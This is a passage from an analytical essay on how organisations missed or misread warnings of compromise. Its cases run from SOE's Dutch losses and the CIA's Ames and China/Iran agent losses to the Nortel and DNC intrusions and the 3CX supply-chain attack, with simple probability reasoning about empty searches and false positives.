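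A different theory is that the British sacrificed the agents on purpose. A Dutch lawyer alleged this in a pamphlet in 1949, and *Dossier Nordpol* (Wolters, 2003), a doctoral thesis, made a much more careful case for it. Wolters argues that the British realized the Germans had caught Lauwers and decided to exploit it. In his account, MI6 and the committee that supervised double agents ran the operation without telling SOE's Dutch section. He argues that they wanted to keep German troops in the west, away from the Russian front, and later to suggest that the Allies would land near Calais.

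The theory would explain why a missing check that alarmed MI6 in February 1942 had no effect at SOE in March, and the British did use double agents to mislead the Germans about the Normandy landings. But Becker and Becker object that Wolters bases his conclusion on unproven assumptions, without any established fact to support it, and ignores contrary evidence. Because so much of the archive is missing, the lack of an incriminating document is fairly weak evidence against the theory. The behaviour of the supposed conspirators is stronger evidence against it. When MI6 learned in June 1943 that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists, it passed on the news, which reached SOE. A service secretly protecting the deception would have had every reason to suppress that news.

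The Foreign Office's private papers are also evidence against a plot. In 1949 its officials did not know what had happened and worried that the conspiracy theories might contain some truth. One of them, Ivo Mallet, considered treason, a plan to destroy the network, and a plan to sacrifice agents so that Schreieder would look more valuable to his German superiors while secretly working for Britain. Mallet thought the least unlikely explanation was that SOE had missed the signs through stupidity, laziness or carelessness. MI6 assured the Foreign Office that Schreieder had never worked for the British. MI6 had an interest in denying it, but it gave this assurance in confidence to colleagues who badly needed to know the truth. Foot, who had full access to the surviving official papers, also rejected the idea of a deliberate sacrifice.

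## The CIA's lost agents, in 1985 and after 2010

Many people in the Netherlands blamed SOE's losses on a traitor in London, though no good evidence of one ever emerged. In 1985 the CIA began losing its agents in the Soviet Union. It spent years pursuing other explanations, but there was a traitor at its headquarters. From about 2010 the CIA also lost agents in China and Iran. Investigators found a suspected traitor, but a compromised communications system probably caused more of the losses.

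### Edward Lee Howard and the agents he never knew

The first signs of the losses came in May and June 1985, when Moscow suddenly recalled one CIA source and the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, stopped another from meeting a CIA officer. By the end of the summer the CIA blamed Edward Lee Howard, whom it had trained for a post in Moscow and then dismissed in 1983. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected in August, had seen cables about a source called "Robert", and the CIA worked out that this was Howard. In September Howard evaded FBI surveillance and fled, eventually settling in the Soviet Union.

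Howard had betrayed CIA operations, but he could not have caused all the losses. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes three important agents whose arrests the CIA discovered between September 1985 and January 1986. The Soviets later executed all three, and Howard had not known about any of them. The CIA's Soviet division therefore realized by the end of 1985 that it needed another explanation. According to a 1988 count, the CIA had lost 16 recruited agents in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he had not known about the other six.

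Aldrich Ames had betrayed them. He headed the branch that checked whether the CIA's Soviet agents were genuine and secure, so he could find out who nearly all of them were. In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, he offered the KGB the names of two or three Soviet volunteers for $50,000. He believed that the KGB already controlled these men and would learn nothing new from their names. On 13 June, on his own initiative, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most valuable CIA and FBI sources. Ames was also one of the three officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said.

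The speed of the arrests confused the CIA. Its spy-catchers believed that the KGB would protect a source inside the CIA and would never arrest everyone he named at once. The German naval staff had made a similar argument about the lone submarine at Tarafal Bay. The premise was reasonable, and the KGB later told Ames that it regretted the arrests and believed its political leaders had felt forced to order them. But the KGB would have had the same reason to protect a tap on the CIA's communications. The arrests were surprising under either explanation, so they were little help in deciding between a mole and a tap.

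### Tapped communications or careless agents

The CIA first suspected that the KGB had penetrated its communications with the field. In late 1985 it ran tests to see whether the KGB would react, and noticed no response. This was fairly good evidence that the KGB was not reading the tested channels. A cautious enemy might have ignored the bait, but the KGB was arresting agents with what one CIA officer called "reckless abandon".

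William Casey, the CIA's director, asked a senior official to review the lost cases. The official concluded in nine or ten pages that problems evident in each case could explain its loss. According to the CIA's inspector general, the agency never completely rejected the theory that each case contained "the seeds of its own destruction".

This theory had two weaknesses. Almost any secret agent's file probably records some mistakes, so the reviewers needed to know whether the lost agents had made more than the agents who survived. The team that took over the inquiry never made a full comparison. The theory also required many agents to fail separately in the same short period. If the CIA normally lost four agents to mistakes every two years (an invented figure), the chance of losing 16 or more to separate mistakes in two years would be about one in 200,000.

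In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply cut the number of people who could see its new cases and the messages about them. The new agents seemed to survive, and some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem. But the new agents' survival suggested that a person had betrayed the earlier ones, because having fewer readers at headquarters would not have stopped a tap on the line. The KGB might also have decided to make fewer arrests.

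The restrictions show that the division had not ruled out a traitor, but it was reluctant to look for one among its own officers. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the Howard case in 1986 found a "fundamental inability" in the division "to think the unthinkable", that a colleague could be a spy. Casey sent the head of the CIA's clandestine service a furious memo about this in June, but it had little effect on the search.

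### The KGB's false leads

The KGB promoted false explanations for the losses. It spread the word among its own staff that Howard was mainly to blame. It also gave false explanations for the arrests to people Ames had identified as CIA sources, let them pass the stories on, and then arrested them too. It made one prisoner contact somebody in the United States as if he were still free. In June 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that five of the lost agents had been caught because of their own or their handlers' poor technique, and analysts spent much of the next two years checking his account.

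The CIA recognized some of these stories as deceptions and by late 1986 suspected a pattern. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this did not bring investigators closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a traitor. The KGB would have told much the same stories to protect a tap. But if Howard and careless agents had really accounted for the losses, the KGB would have had no need to invent stories, so each exposed deception should have counted against both of those explanations.

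An unplanned false lead took up much of 1987. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow, confessed to a relationship with the KGB, and another guard said Lonetree had let its officers into the building. If so, they might have read the CIA's files there. The second guard withdrew his statement, and by the end of August most of the CIA's team had abandoned the theory. Ames wrote to the KGB in September that the Lonetree case would divert attention from him.

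### A search without suspects

The CIA did not set up a dedicated team until October 1986, with only four people, two of them retired officers brought back for the job. Managers kept the team small so that a traitor would be less likely to hear about it. They supported the work without pressing for results, which one officer explained by saying that people don't call their doctor every five minutes to ask whether they have cancer. The team looked for features that the lost cases had in common but drew up no formal list of suspects.

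The FBI had lost two important sources and also formed a team to investigate. As many as 250 employees in its Washington office alone had probably known about these sources. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the team did not check whether any of these employees had sudden wealth or unreported Soviet contacts. In September 1987 it reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI, but did not explain that it had hardly looked for one. The Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) records that FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied intermittently from 1979 to 2001.

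The FBI team disbanded after its report. The CIA's team became part of a new counterintelligence centre in 1988, and its members had to help set up the centre. One investigator handled the inquiries into individual employees and a related inquiry into another CIA office. The office inquiry produced ten suspects by October 1988, but he found "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. He also spent a year on an officer whose unexplained money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

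By 1988 the FBI's counterintelligence experts were convinced that a person had betrayed the agents. The CIA still had no consensus in the autumn of 1989, although it had told the FBI in 1988 that its tests had found no tap and that the Lonetree theory had failed. Each negative result should have made a traitor seem more likely, but nobody intensified the search for one.

### Ames's money

In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. The colleague knew that Ames had been short of money before a posting to Rome, that his wife's family was not rich, and that he had known about the lost agents. Ames had just bought a house for $540,000, and public records showed no mortgage. This information did not lead to an FBI investigation for more than three years.

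| Date | What the CIA learned about Ames | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1990 | He had made three cash transactions worth about $50,000 in total | The investigator left for a two-month course, and nobody replaced him |
| April 1991 | Colleagues described his spending, and one would not have been surprised if he was a spy | A security officer found no counterintelligence implications |
| April 1991 | He failed one polygraph question, then passed four days later | The investigators became less suspicious |
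| July 1991 | An officer in Bogotá, with very little information, reported that his wife's family was prosperous | The investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn |
| June 1992 | He was charging up to $30,000 a month to credit cards | The investigators continued to examine his finances |
| August 1992 | Large cash deposits had followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat | The investigators focused on him but did not ask the FBI to open a case |

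Some of the doubt was reasonable. A rich wife could explain an expensive house, and the same investigator had just seen another suspect cleared because of an inheritance. But the colleague's tip already contradicted Ames's story about his wife's family, and the CIA took 20 months to send anyone to check it. Ames had prepared a notarized letter describing the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, but he said nobody ever asked him about it.

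The deposits were much stronger evidence than the spending. The CIA had authorized Ames to cultivate the diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin, as a possible source, so the meetings alone proved nothing. But Ames usually made his deposits on the business day after a meeting. The FBI identified at least 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, or roughly 300 business days, so a deposit on a random day would have followed a meeting about one time in 20. All three deposits would have done so by chance about one time in 8,000. Payments for spying, handed over at the meetings, would easily explain this pattern, whereas rich in-laws had no reason to send money on those particular days.

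According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, investigators could have found this pattern in 1987 or 1988. The bank had records of the deposits, and the FBI had noticed the meetings and asked the CIA why Ames was not reporting them. Only about forty CIA employees had known about all the lost agents, so checking each of them for unexplained wealth and contacts would have been manageable.

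The two agencies set up a joint team in 1991. It identified 198 employees with access to the lost cases and chose 29 for closer attention, including Ames. In March 1993 it reported that it was "virtually certain" the KGB had had a source inside the CIA, and the FBI opened its investigation. FBI agents found notes in Ames's rubbish about secret meetings and files on his home computer about his dealings with the KGB. They arrested him on 21 February 1994, almost nine years after he first approached the Soviet embassy. The Soviets had executed at least ten of the people he betrayed.

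### Agents in China and Iran

Over about two years starting in late 2010, the Chinese authorities broke up the CIA's network in China. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that up to 20 sources were killed or imprisoned. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that the Chinese executed dozens. Iran arrested many of the CIA's agents at about the same time. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, so the totals are uncertain.

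The investigators considered nearly the same explanations as their predecessors had in the 1980s. According to DW, some suspected a traitor, others thought the Chinese had penetrated the system agents used to contact the CIA, and others blamed careless spying.

To use the contact system, an agent visited what looked like an ordinary website about news, weather or sport, which concealed a program for exchanging messages with the CIA. The CIA had used the system in the Middle East before taking it to China, where counterintelligence was more sophisticated. Business Insider, summarizing the Foreign Policy article, reports that officials assumed nobody could break into the system.

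Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) explains in general terms why the sites were recognizable. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, started with one site that an Iranian agent had used and searched archived web pages and old internet scans for others like it. They found 885 sites in at least 29 languages, most of them active at various times between 2004 and 2013. Many contained similar hidden code, and some had consecutive internet addresses registered to apparently fictitious American companies. The researchers judged that a motivated amateur who knew of one site could probably have mapped the network while it was running.

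Once a government had such a list, it could watch for people in its own country who visited the sites. The sites' code also revealed their purpose. *On Agent Compromise in the Field*, Dorfman's essay on his own and Reuters' reporting, notes that it contained words such as "password" and "message". *CIA Network Exposed Through Insecure Communications System* (Schneier, 2018), which draws on the Foreign Policy article, says that some links even led back to the CIA's own website.

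The whole system was therefore broken, because the capture of one agent could lead to the exposure of agents in many other countries. Citizen Lab showed how China and Iran could have found the sites, but it could not show that they found them this way.

The CIA reportedly used a separate, temporary communications system for sources it had not yet vetted. Former officials told Foreign Policy that the FBI and the National Security Agency tested this system once the CIA suspected a compromise. The two agencies found that an expert who got into it could also reach the system used by trusted agents, according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion opened by mkeeter. In 1985, by contrast, tests of the CIA's communications had found nothing.

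Hosseini, an Iranian agent who had used one of the sites, found that his interrogators seemed to know everything already. He wondered whether the CIA had sold him out, according to Global Village Space, which reprinted part of the Reuters investigation. SOE's captured agents in the Netherlands had suspected London for the same reason. Reuters concluded that the faulty system had probably exposed Hosseini.

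The system cannot explain every loss in Iran, however. Reuters interviewed six former agents, and only Hosseini said that the CIA had given him the messaging tool, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*. Dorfman describes another man whom an American official told to come back to the consulate in Istanbul, although the CIA knew that Iranian intelligence was watching the building. (Six men who survived prison and agreed to talk are not a representative sample, so nobody should read the proportion as one in six.)

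### John Reidy's complaint

John Reidy, a contractor, says he warned the CIA of a disaster. He worked for companies that supplied staff to the agency, and his complaint covers 2005 to 2011, according to emptywheel's *Is the Intelligence Community Inspector General Trying to Give Contractors Whistleblower Protections* (2015). In 2010 he complained to the CIA's inspector general, alleging fraud involving contractors and describing a "massive" and "catastrophic" intelligence failure caused by a bungled foreign operation, according to Intel Today's *CIA Contractor Denounces Frauds, Massive & Catastrophic Intel Failure* (2017). He has also referred to a 2007 incident that he cannot discuss because it is classified.

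Reidy lost his job in 2011, after arranging to testify to the House intelligence committee. He says this was retaliation. In October 2014 he appealed against the CIA's handling of his case, and the following year the inspector general for the intelligence agencies sent the case back to the CIA for another review. The CIA declined to comment, according to Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*.

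The public version of Reidy's appeal is heavily censored, and few people saw its significance until 2018. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, credits Yahoo News with linking it to the compromise of the contact system. Yahoo reported that Reidy had recognized the system's weakness years before the compromise and that nobody had acted on his report.

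That may well be true, but the public record confirms only part of it. It shows that Reidy complained in 2010, the year the losses in China began. Claims about how much earlier he raised the alarm, and how precisely he identified the websites, depend on classified papers and the reporters' sources. Even a warning in 2010 would have been useful, since the system stayed in use until 2013. Dorfman asked former officials over several years whether anyone had suffered professionally for the failure and heard of no one.

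### Jerry Chun Shing Lee and the websites

The FBI began investigating the Chinese losses around 2012 and came to suspect Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* reported that agents arrested him in January 2018. Prosecutors first charged him with keeping classified information, then added conspiracy to commit espionage in May. They alleged that he had received tens of thousands of dollars to supply information to Chinese intelligence, according to The War Zone's *China's Dismantling Of CIA Spy Ring Highlights Growing Dystopian-Like Surveillance State*.

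Lee pleaded guilty, but Responsible Statecraft's *The CIA's hypocrisy on 'sources and methods'* (2022) argues that his alleged espionage could not account for all the lost sources. Many of Dorfman's sources doubted that Lee had caused any of the losses and blamed the contact system instead. These former officials may have had their own reasons for blaming it, but the losses in Iran support their view. A traitor who knew the CIA's agents in China would not necessarily have known those in Iran, but both groups used versions of the same system. Dorfman and his colleague Jenna McLaughlin also reported that China and Iran may have helped each other, though this is unconfirmed.

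The easier explanation for the CIA to accept was a technical fault in 1985 and a traitor after 2010. A technical fault would have spared the agency from suspecting its own officers. After 2010, it could blame a traitor who had already left, whereas a faulty contact system meant that the agency itself had endangered agents around the world. An investigator who had learned from the Ames case to always look for a traitor might have caught Lee but left the websites running, while one who always suspected the system first would still have been testing communications in 1986 as Ames carried documents out of the building.

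More than one explanation can also be true. Howard and Ames were betraying operations in 1985, and the KGB may have learned about some agents from both men. In China, Lee could have betrayed some agents while the websites exposed others. He could also have told the Chinese what sort of website to look for, although that is speculation.

The CIA counted what Howard could have known, and a similar count could help separate the causes of the losses in China. Investigators would need to know how many of the lost agents the CIA recruited after Lee lost access to its secrets, since he could not have named those agents from memory. They would also need to know how many never used the websites, which could not have directly exposed them. Neither number is public, and it has not been proven that Lee's information led to the death of any particular agent.

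## Warnings from insiders and the FBI at Nortel and the Democratic National Committee

John Reidy's complaint to the CIA was a direct warning from an insider. In 2004, security staff at Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications equipment maker, warned their own company. In 2015, the FBI warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party's national organization. Both organizations looked into the warnings, but intruders apparently kept their access to Nortel for another five years, and the DNC took almost eight months to confirm that the FBI was right.

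### Seven executives' passwords

In 2004 Brian Shields, a security adviser at Nortel, discovered that intruders were entering the company's network with passwords stolen from seven senior executives, including the chief executive. The Wall Street Journal published his account in February 2012. According to the Benton Institute's *Chinese Hackers Suspected In Long-Term Nortel Breach*, which summarizes the article, the intruders had been getting in since at least 2000 and had downloaded technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails.

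Nortel changed the passwords and opened an investigation, but wound it down after six months for lack of progress, according to Graham Cluley's *Nortel veteran claims Chinese hackers stole its data for nearly 10 years*. New passwords would have been enough if the intruders had only stolen the old ones, but they had also hidden spying software on employees' computers. Such software can record a new password as the user types it, or let an intruder in without one. Investigators took years to realize how far it had spread.

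Nortel's network later showed signs that the intruders were still there. Every month or so, a few computers sent small bursts of data to an internet address in Shanghai, according to a passage from the Journal in TechSpot's *Nortel's internal network "owned" by hackers for almost a decade*. The password thieves had used the same address, and a harmless program was unlikely to pick it by chance. Without that match, the bursts would have meant little, because ordinary programs also contact distant addresses, for instance to check for updates.

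Shields says that he recommended better protection and that managers ignored him. The attacks continued intermittently until Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009, according to Datamation's *Chinese Hackers Suspected in Long-Term Nortel Breach*. Going by these dates, the intruders had access for about nine years, and Nortel knew about the stolen passwords for more than half of that time.

Mike Zafirovski, the chief executive from 2005 to 2009, told the Journal that people who had looked at the hacking "did not believe it was a real issue". DLP Digest's *Wall Street Journal Chinese Hackers* (2012) reports that he also said nobody had raised the matter as something to disclose to buyers of Nortel's businesses, and that it was "a real, real stretch" to think the infiltration could spread to them. The risk was more plausible than he suggested, because a buyer could have let the intruders in by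 connecting infected Nortel computers to its own network, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

### How much rests on Shields's account

Nearly everything known about the case comes from the Journal's article, which relied heavily on Shields. The start date, the extent of the theft and the ignored advice are all his claims. *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012) quotes him as saying, "They had access to everything," but this describes what the intruders could have taken, and they may have copied much less.

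CBC News, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Hackers Had Unfettered Access To Nortel Networks For a Decade*, attributes the finding that Nortel "did nothing from a security standpoint" to an internal report. TechSpot attributes the same words to Shields. Both may be correct, since Shields led the investigation and could have written the report. If so, the report does not independently confirm his account. The phrase is also an exaggeration, because Nortel did change the passwords.

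Zafirovski's reply is better evidence because he had good reason to deny the hacking but disputed only how serious it was. It therefore seems safe to accept that intruders got in and that people at Nortel examined the problem and dismissed it. It is much less certain that the intruders were there continuously from 2000 to 2009.

It is also unclear who the hackers were. The Chinese government denied involvement, and security analysts said someone elsewhere could have routed the data through hijacked computers in Shanghai. Nortel did not need to know who was responsible, since it would have had to remove the same software in any case.

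### The theft and Nortel's collapse

Nortel might well have gone bankrupt even if nobody had stolen anything. It had other serious troubles, including the crash in the telecommunications industry that began in 2000 and an accounting scandal a few years later.

The theft may have hurt Nortel, but the claim that it destroyed the company is unproven. Proving it would require evidence that a competitor obtained Nortel's files, used them in its products or bids, and won business that Nortel would otherwise have kept, and that this business would have been enough to save the company. The accounts of the Journal's investigation establish none of this, and they trace the data only as far as Shanghai.

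### A call to the help desk

In September 2015, FBI agent Adrian Hawkins called the DNC's switchboard, which transferred him to the help desk. He warned that hackers known as "the Dukes" had compromised at least one DNC computer, according to Lipton, Sanger and Shane's *The Perfect Weapon* (2016), a New York Times investigation. The FBI linked the group to the Russian government and had spent years trying to remove it from the unclassified email systems of the White House and the State Department.

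The help desk passed the call to Yared Tamene, the DNC's IT director, who worked for an outside contractor. Lipton, Sanger and Shane report that Tamene was not sure the caller really was an FBI agent, a sensible doubt since fraudsters often pose as officials. In his sworn testimony to Congress two years later, he did not mention this doubt. He said he had taken the warning very seriously, and rated his concern at the time as four or five out of ten (House Intelligence Committee, *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*, 2017).

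Hawkins asked Tamene to look for traffic to a web address with a particular ending, but did not say when the traffic had occurred, which computer had sent it or where it had gone. Tamene's team searched the logs of the firewall, which controls traffic between the DNC's network and the internet. The team also looked for signs of the Dukes that a security company had described in an article, but found nothing in either search.

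Tamene did not realize that other security companies called the Dukes APT29 or Cozy Bear, so he may have missed useful descriptions of the group's methods. emptywheel's *The DNC's Evolving Story About When They Knew They Were Targeted* (2016) links to a report that did use the name "the Dukes". The security company F-Secure published it on 17 September 2015, under a title that called the group's activities "7 years of Russian cyber espionage". Tamene could not recall the exact date of Hawkins's first call, so the report may have come out just after it, but it was available when Hawkins called again in October.

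Hawkins contacted Tamene at least once a month that autumn and winter. Each time he described similar activity from three or four weeks earlier, which other intelligence agencies had reported to the FBI. Tamene searched again after each conversation, but never called Hawkins himself. By December he worried that the firewall might not be recording the right kind of traffic, and he got approval to buy a new one. It began monitoring the network in March.

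Hawkins and Tamene finally met in February 2016. Hawkins handed over a few stapled strips of paper listing the times of suspicious connections in December, with the web addresses blacked out. Tamene found the times very helpful and searched the logs from November to January, but again found nothing. The FBI then asked about deceptive emails that the same hackers had sent to DNC staff. Filters had blocked all but one, and its recipient had deleted it unopened. This was reassuring about those emails, but it did not show whether the hackers had already got in some other way.

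In April the FBI asked for records from the DNC's email servers. Tamene needed permission to hand these over, so he insisted on involving the chief operating officer and the DNC's lawyers. By his account, the need for legal approval brought them into the matter, more than six months after the first warning.

### Two groups of intruders

On 28 April 2016, the day before the DNC sent those records, Tamene's team saw somebody opening the password stores of several users on one of its servers. They considered whether a harmless fault was the cause, because badly written programs sometimes behave in ways that look hostile, but they kept checking until about three in the morning. On 1 May the DNC brought in CrowdStrike, a security company.

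CrowdStrike installed its own monitoring tools and within about two weeks had found two separate groups, the Dukes and Fancy Bear (also known as APT28). Fancy Bear had opened the password stores. iTnews' *How Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee* summarizes a US government report that dates the Dukes' intrusion to the summer of 2015 and Fancy Bear's to the spring of 2016. The DNC therefore discovered the Dukes, the intruders Hawkins had been describing, only because a group that was easier to detect had joined them. Tamene recalled that the two groups had compromised about 38 systems between them. The DNC removed them in June.

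If the DNC had confirmed the first intrusion in the autumn, it would probably have installed better monitoring before the second group arrived. The monitoring might not have kept that group out, but it would have given the DNC a better chance of catching the group early. On 22 July WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the DNC's emails.

Tamene, who was defending his own work, said under oath that he searched repeatedly and reported each conversation to his supervisor. If his account is accurate, the Washington Free Beacon's headline, *DNC Ignored FBI Warnings Regarding Russian Cyber Attack*, is too harsh on him. The Times investigation blamed the DNC for "missed signals" and for continually underestimating the attack, which is fair to the organization as a whole.

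### What a day's work could have settled

Tamene could have checked the caller's identity in a few minutes by calling the FBI's published number and asking for Hawkins. Hawkins could also have gone to the DNC's offices with his badge, since the FBI's field office and the DNC's headquarters were both in Washington. Cluley argues in *The shocking failure in how the FBI warned the DNC* that the FBI should have done this.

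Tamene could also have tested his search by asking a colleague to open a harmless web page whose address had the same ending, then checking whether the visit appeared in the firewall's logs. If it had not, he would have known in September that his empty search did not rule out a breach, which he only began to suspect in December.

The DNC could have called in experts in September if its lawyers had known about the warning and taken it seriously. Michael Sussmann, a partner at the DNC's law firm, had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department and knew a former senior FBI official at CrowdStrike. In the spring, the DNC was talking to CrowdStrike three days after it saw someone opening its password stores.

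The FBI could have called the DNC's chief executive, given Tamene the group's other names and supplied the times of the suspicious traffic from the start. Hawkins may have held back some details to protect intelligence sources, but he eventually provided the times. The Daily Beast's *FBI Delayed Warning DNC of Russian Hacks* (2016), relaying a Reuters report, describes the FBI telling the DNC to look for unusual activity without explaining why. That account understates what Hawkins told Tamene, who remembered hearing about the Dukes in the first call and about Russians in November.

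A Senate inquiry later criticized both the FBI and the DNC for poor communication, CyberScoop reported. It found that the FBI had relied too much on the victim to act and had no process for raising an unheeded warning with someone more senior. The FBI eventually tried to reach the DNC's leaders, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Word also spread slowly inside the government, and the White House's own cybersecurity coordinator first learned of the intrusion from a newspaper in June 2016. FBI officials have since told WIRED that they now warn victims faster and at a higher level, according to Slashdot's *The FBI Botches Its DNC Hack Warning In 2016*.

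### What an empty search is worth

In both cases the person who received or raised the warning could do little about it. Shields could investigate, but he could not make Nortel's managers pay for better security. Tamene lacked the right tools and the authority to hire someone who had them. The FBI had also asked him to be discreet in case the hackers were reading the DNC's email, so he reported to his supervisor only in person or by telephone. He did not know what the supervisor did with the information. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that a written warning could reach the DNC's leaders only on paper.

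The value of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find an intruder. If a search of a clean network always comes back empty, then:

*odds of a compromise after an empty search = odds before × chance that the search would miss an intruder*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning from the FBI means there is an 80% chance that an organization has been compromised. Someone who suspects the caller is an impostor might put the chance at 45%.

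| Chance that the search would find an intruder | Probability of a compromise after an empty search, starting from 80% | Starting from 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 17% | 4% |

Tamene's search was probably close to the top row. Even if he seriously doubted the caller, there would still have been a 40% chance that hackers were inside the network, which easily justifies calling in an expert. Repeating the search each month added little, because if the firewall did not record the traffic in September, the same search would miss similar traffic in October and November.

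Tamene told the committee that it is hard to prove a negative and that he was no less concerned after the searches found nothing. But nobody above him brought in outside help until May, so the DNC in effect treated the searches as evidence that it had not been hacked. Nortel did the same more openly when it wound down its investigation for lack of progress.

### How often the warning comes from outside

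Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the breaches it investigates. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 52% of the victims in its 2025 investigations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% the year before. Another 34% learned of it from an outside party, such as a government agency, a security company or a customer. In the remaining 14% of cases, the attackers announced the intrusion themselves, often to demand a ransom. Outsiders gave the first warning in about two-fifths of the cases that the attackers did not announce.

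The median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program installed on equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor, lasted 393 days on average. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered a typical espionage case, they would already have deleted the entries showing how the intruder got in. A summary of the same report on longform.social gives a median of 25 days when outsiders reported the intrusion and nine when the victim found it.

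These figures describe one company's clients, who had usually found a serious problem and could afford to hire investigators. The figures omit undiscovered intrusions, which are likely to include some of the longest. The mix of cases also changes from year to year, so the rise from 43% to 52% may not mean that organizations in general are getting better at detection. The published summary doesn't separate espionage from other attacks when it counts who gave the warning. Because spies have no reason to send a ransom note, espionage victims may depend more on outsiders than the overall figure of 34% suggests.

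The figures also count only the time before discovery, so they would put Nortel's intrusion at about four years, from 2000 to 2004, and leave out the five years that followed.

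## Customers' alerts at 3CX and Microsoft

Customers can also notice a compromise before the vendor does. In March 2023, customers of 3CX, a maker of telephone software, reported that their security products were blocking its application, and 3CX decided that the products were wrong. Three months later, the US State Department told Microsoft about unusual activity in the department's email. Microsoft investigated at once but spent the first ten days looking for the wrong kind of break-in.

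### A week of complaints at 3CX

3CX's application lets people make calls, chat and hold video meetings over the internet. More than 600,000 organizations use it, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*.

On Wednesday 22 March, the security company SentinelOne began seeing a spike in detections of the application. Its product, which monitors how programs behave, automatically blocked it. Over the next week, customers complained on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne had flagged and removed their phone software. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the forum's moderators seemed to attribute this to an error by SentinelOne and told customers to raise it with that company.

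Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, had also seen an alert. He later said his company had not ignored it. Staff had uploaded the application to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. They tried again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea explained that security products often flagged internet phone software, so "we didn't take it that seriously".

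On Wednesday 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023), which had found the intruders at the DNC, reported malicious activity coming from the application. The application carried 3CX's genuine digital signature, but it was contacting servers that the attackers controlled and installing further malware. In a few cases, someone was operating the infected computer by hand. SentinelOne and Sophos published warnings the same day.

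3CX confirmed the problem on Thursday the 30th and told customers to uninstall the application. CrowdStrike analyzed the signed installer and confirmed on Friday that it was malicious.

In a later statement, 3CX dated the first report to 29 March and left out the complaints from the week before. Huntress, a security company that examined the malware, found that one part of it waited seven days before contacting the attackers. If 3CX had withdrawn the update on the first or second day of complaints, many customers could have removed the malware while it was still dormant.

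### An infected program from another company

3CX at first thought the fault was in "one of the bundled libraries", ready-made code built into its application. The malicious file was named after FFmpeg, a free multimedia library. But FFmpeg's developers pointed out that they publish only source code, not compiled files, according to *Mandiant*, a follow-up article by TechTarget. Galea conceded that the hackers might have got into 3CX's own systems.

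Hackers had broken into 3CX's network. The company hired Mandiant, whose findings appear in 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for trading futures, on a personal computer. The program came from its maker's website with a valid signature, but hackers had hidden malware in it. They apparently stole the employee's 3CX password, and two days after infecting the computer they used it to enter the company's network. They gave one of their tools the same file name as Microsoft's antivirus program. Eventually they took over the servers on which 3CX built the Windows and Mac versions of its application.

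3CX itself had therefore signed the malicious application, much as the software company SolarWinds had unknowingly sent its customers Russian hackers' code in a trusted update in 2020. The signature proved that the application came from 3CX, but not that the company knew what was in it.

X_TRADER was an unlikely way into 3CX, because its maker, Trading Technologies, had retired it in April 2020 and only 97 people downloaded the infected version, which stayed on the company's website until August 2022. Google's researchers revealed early in 2022 that North Korean hackers had planted malicious code on the same website, but Zero Day notes that the researchers were evidently unaware of the infected program.

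The evidence that North Korea was responsible is fairly strong. CrowdStrike found that the malware's messages had the same structure and encryption key as those in an earlier campaign, which it had confidently attributed to a North Korean group. Unrelated hackers would be unlikely to use the same key. Mandiant, which had access to 3CX's network, also had high confidence in a North Korean link.

### Why "false positive" is usually the right answer

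A false positive is a security alert raised by harmless activity. Most alerts are false positives even when the detector is good, because malicious activity is so rare.

Suppose one event in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious events but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless ones. In ten million events, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and raise 99,999 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real, so somebody who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

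Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, which trains security staff, noted that Microsoft's antivirus program had wrongly classified many links to Zoom, the video-meeting service, as malicious that week. He still criticized 3CX and thought its delay had probably caused its customers significant harm.

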